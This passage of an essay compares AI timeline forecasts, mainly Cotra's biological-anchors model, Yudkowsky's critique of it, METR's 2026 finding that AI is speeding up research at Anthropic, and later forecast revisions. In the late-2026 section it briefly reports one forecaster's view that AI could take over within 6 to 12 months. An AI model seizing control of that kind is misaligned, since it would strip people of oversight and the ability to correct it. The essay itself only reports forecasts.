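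Another forecaster recalled replacing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet, soon after it came out, with one they found more plausible, and getting a median of about 2030. This shows how little the model constrains the answer. But Cotra had written down every assumption, so people could argue about each number and later find out who was right about some of them, whereas Yudkowsky's own forecast gives critics much less to check.

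### Was test-time compute a new paradigm?

The two sides also disagree about the reasoning models that companies began to release in 2024. These models use more *test-time compute*, the computation a model does while answering. Alexander considers this too small a change to count as the paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind. The LessWrong reply calls it "exactly the kind of thing" Yudkowsky meant. Its author points out that progress sped up even though GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, compared with increases of about a hundredfold between earlier generations.

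Progress sped up, but not enormously. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reports that METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days. The doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt estimated that progress had become about 50% faster.

Test-time compute can't explain most of the error in Cotra's date. Even the tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated for the first reasoning models on some tests is only one order of magnitude out of 12, or a little under two years of growth at the rate Cotra and Davidson expected. The estimate of threefold annual improvement in algorithms also comes from models released before 2024, so Cotra's figure was already too low before the first reasoning models.

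One commenter on the LessWrong reply agreed that reasoning models had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but thought this would be hard to repeat because long answers soon cost more than paying a person to do the work. The commenter also estimated that the training behind these models is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than learning to predict text.

Yudkowsky's argument didn't require a new paradigm, so it matters less whether reasoning models count as one. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he wrote that a modest improvement within deep learning "would obviate your calculations" if it halved the compute required faster than every two years. Threefold progress a year halves it every seven and a half months, so by that standard ordinary algorithmic progress was enough to invalidate Cotra's calculation.

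### Scoring Yudkowsky

Although Yudkowsky named no year, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* contains several statements that later events bear on.

He suspected that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would stop helping at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Nobody has tested this directly, because developers have changed both the design and the training since GPT-3. As a guess about where scaling would lead, it was mostly wrong. Alexander notes that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute, have mostly held, and models today can do far more than GPT-4 could. But the guess has some support, since Greenblatt observed in 2025 that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jumps.

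Yudkowsky did worse on mixture-of-experts, which he deliberately chose as an unpromising example of a future advance. Epoch AI lists improvements to mixture-of-experts among the three techniques that made DeepSeek's models cheap to train. But the mistake supports his larger argument that some technique would make the expensive route to human-level AI cheaper than Cotra assumed, since even one he thought unpromising did so.

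Yudkowsky's best prediction was conditional. He wrote that if AI arrived as early as 2025, it might use methods very similar to those of 2021, and Cotra's forecast must then have failed somewhere else. If it arrived around 2040, it would use methods nobody knew about in 2021. Alexander reads this as an either-or argument for a date before 2050, and thinks events have followed the first branch. Yudkowsky gets credit for predicting the direction of the error, but his argument would have looked right in a wide range of futures. It would clearly have been wrong only if AI had taken until 2050, or if scaled-up deep learning had produced it slowly, roughly as Cotra described.

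### What other critics noticed

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would continue. The objection turned out not to matter much, because most of the growth in compute since 2020 has come from bigger budgets. The weakest part of the model was its forecast for algorithms. Nostalgebraist mentioned only in passing that this forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent little time on it.

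Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found the same weakness in 2022. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also argued that the model understated the uncertainty in its forecast because it used fixed numbers, rather than ranges, for algorithmic progress and the price of computing.

If physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year, as expected, the time needed to close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude still depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. It would take about 13 years if better algorithms halve the compute requirement every eight months, and about 22 if they halve it every three years. Cotra's published model gave only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, partly because it left out uncertainty about this rate. Although Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra, his second criticism did not depend on any data.

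### A forecast that ran earlier

Compute-based forecasts don't have to run late. In 2011 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive and 2028 as the mean. In 2023 Legg still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. After reading Kurzweil around the turn of the century, Legg had concluded that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. That growth would make learning algorithms that could use them very valuable, so people would find such algorithms.

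Legg's argument uses no anchors or training formula. He treats insight as a result of cheap computing, much as Carl Shulman did in his reply to Yudkowsky. Vernor Vinge's 1993 speech has held up well for a similar reason. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* quotes Vinge's main forecast of thirty years and his statement that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

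These are two forecasts among many, and with enough forecasters, somebody will be close by luck. Moravec reasoned similarly, and the dates he suggested have mostly passed. But Legg kept the same date for more than a decade while others moved theirs, and by late 2026 many people working in AI had come to agree with it. If Legg is right, simple reasoning from the growth of computing will have predicted the date better than a much more detailed model that used the same growth.

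### Forecasting without brains

The models that followed Cotra's have mostly kept effective compute but dropped her biological anchors. The best known is the AI Futures Model, by the group behind *AI 2027*. It forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, starting with the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

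The modellers still have to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they first estimated this by extrapolating METR's time horizon, but came to see two large weaknesses in that method. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the trend will steepen as effective compute grows, and this can change the forecast date a lot.

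The modellers now prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They assume that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 keeps doubling at regular intervals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, that the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 9. The excess must then reach 8, which takes four doublings, or two years. They also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue.

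Extrapolating from measured AI capabilities is clearly better than estimating how much computation evolution used, because forecasters start from what AI can already do and correct the forecast as new measurements arrive. But they still have to guess what level of capability is enough, just as Cotra had to guess which anchor was right.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The August update made only small changes. A study METR published in November then changed the forecast dates again.

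### An unexpected speedup

A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the team's main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup in AI progress. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This extra research labour comes from AI models that run on the company's chips, so it shouldn't be counted as evidence for progress through human insight.

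The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. The figure also depends on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and says the estimate falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

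The study surprised the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They haven't settled on an explanation, but they all now think that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

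Three methods forecast a superhuman researcher in 2027 or 2028. A straight-line extrapolation of how good AI is at choosing experiments gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Extrapolating what staff report about their own productivity gives the middle of 2028, and the AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These dates are fairly close, but all three methods use much the same recent data from a few companies, so they could all be wrong together.

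If the group is right, Cotra's gap of 12 orders of magnitude was also too wide. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute will have grown by about eight orders of magnitude between the start of 2020 and the end of 2027. If annual growth, measured in orders of magnitude, doubles for the last two of those years, the total is about ten, still well short of 12.

Yudkowsky had warned people not to expect more than about two years' notice, and perhaps less. The AI Futures Project had far better data than Cotra did in 2020 and followed it closely, yet still changed its forecast substantially within three months. This revision fits his warning better than anything in the original dispute did.

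### Forecasts in late 2026

Others have changed their minds too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on her report, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% and suspects some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of these revisions should have come months earlier.

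| Forecaster | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", without a definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | by 2030 |
| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AI that beats top experts at most non-physical work | 2050 |

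Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away, according to Kanchwala (2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The first and last rows of the table come from Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Lee asks how anyone will score the *State of AI Report*'s prediction if it doesn't define its target.

Cotra, who now works at METR, has continued to find her forecasts too cautious. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that a model had reached about 12 hours by early March, up from five hours two and a half months earlier. The measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but she considered her forecast much too low. In August she scored ten other predictions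 for the year and judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics but still far from being able to organise a wedding by itself.

Most other forecasters underestimated progress too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

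The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI found a computer-checked solution to one of those problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September.

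Not every forecast was too slow. Epoch AI reviewed a separate set of predictions for the end of 2025 and found that most of the medians were close. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on employment or economic output by now.

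The LEAP panel, a group of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main exception to the trend towards earlier dates. Its target is AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That is easier than the AI Futures Project's target, AI that can do all white-collar work, yet the panel's median of 2050 is more than 20 years later. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's study, and its members had underestimated progress on several of the measures in Todd's comparison. Those mistakes are a reason to trust the panel's date less, but they concern tests that a computer can mark, and AI could keep beating forecasts on such tests without being able to do much of the work in the panel's definition.
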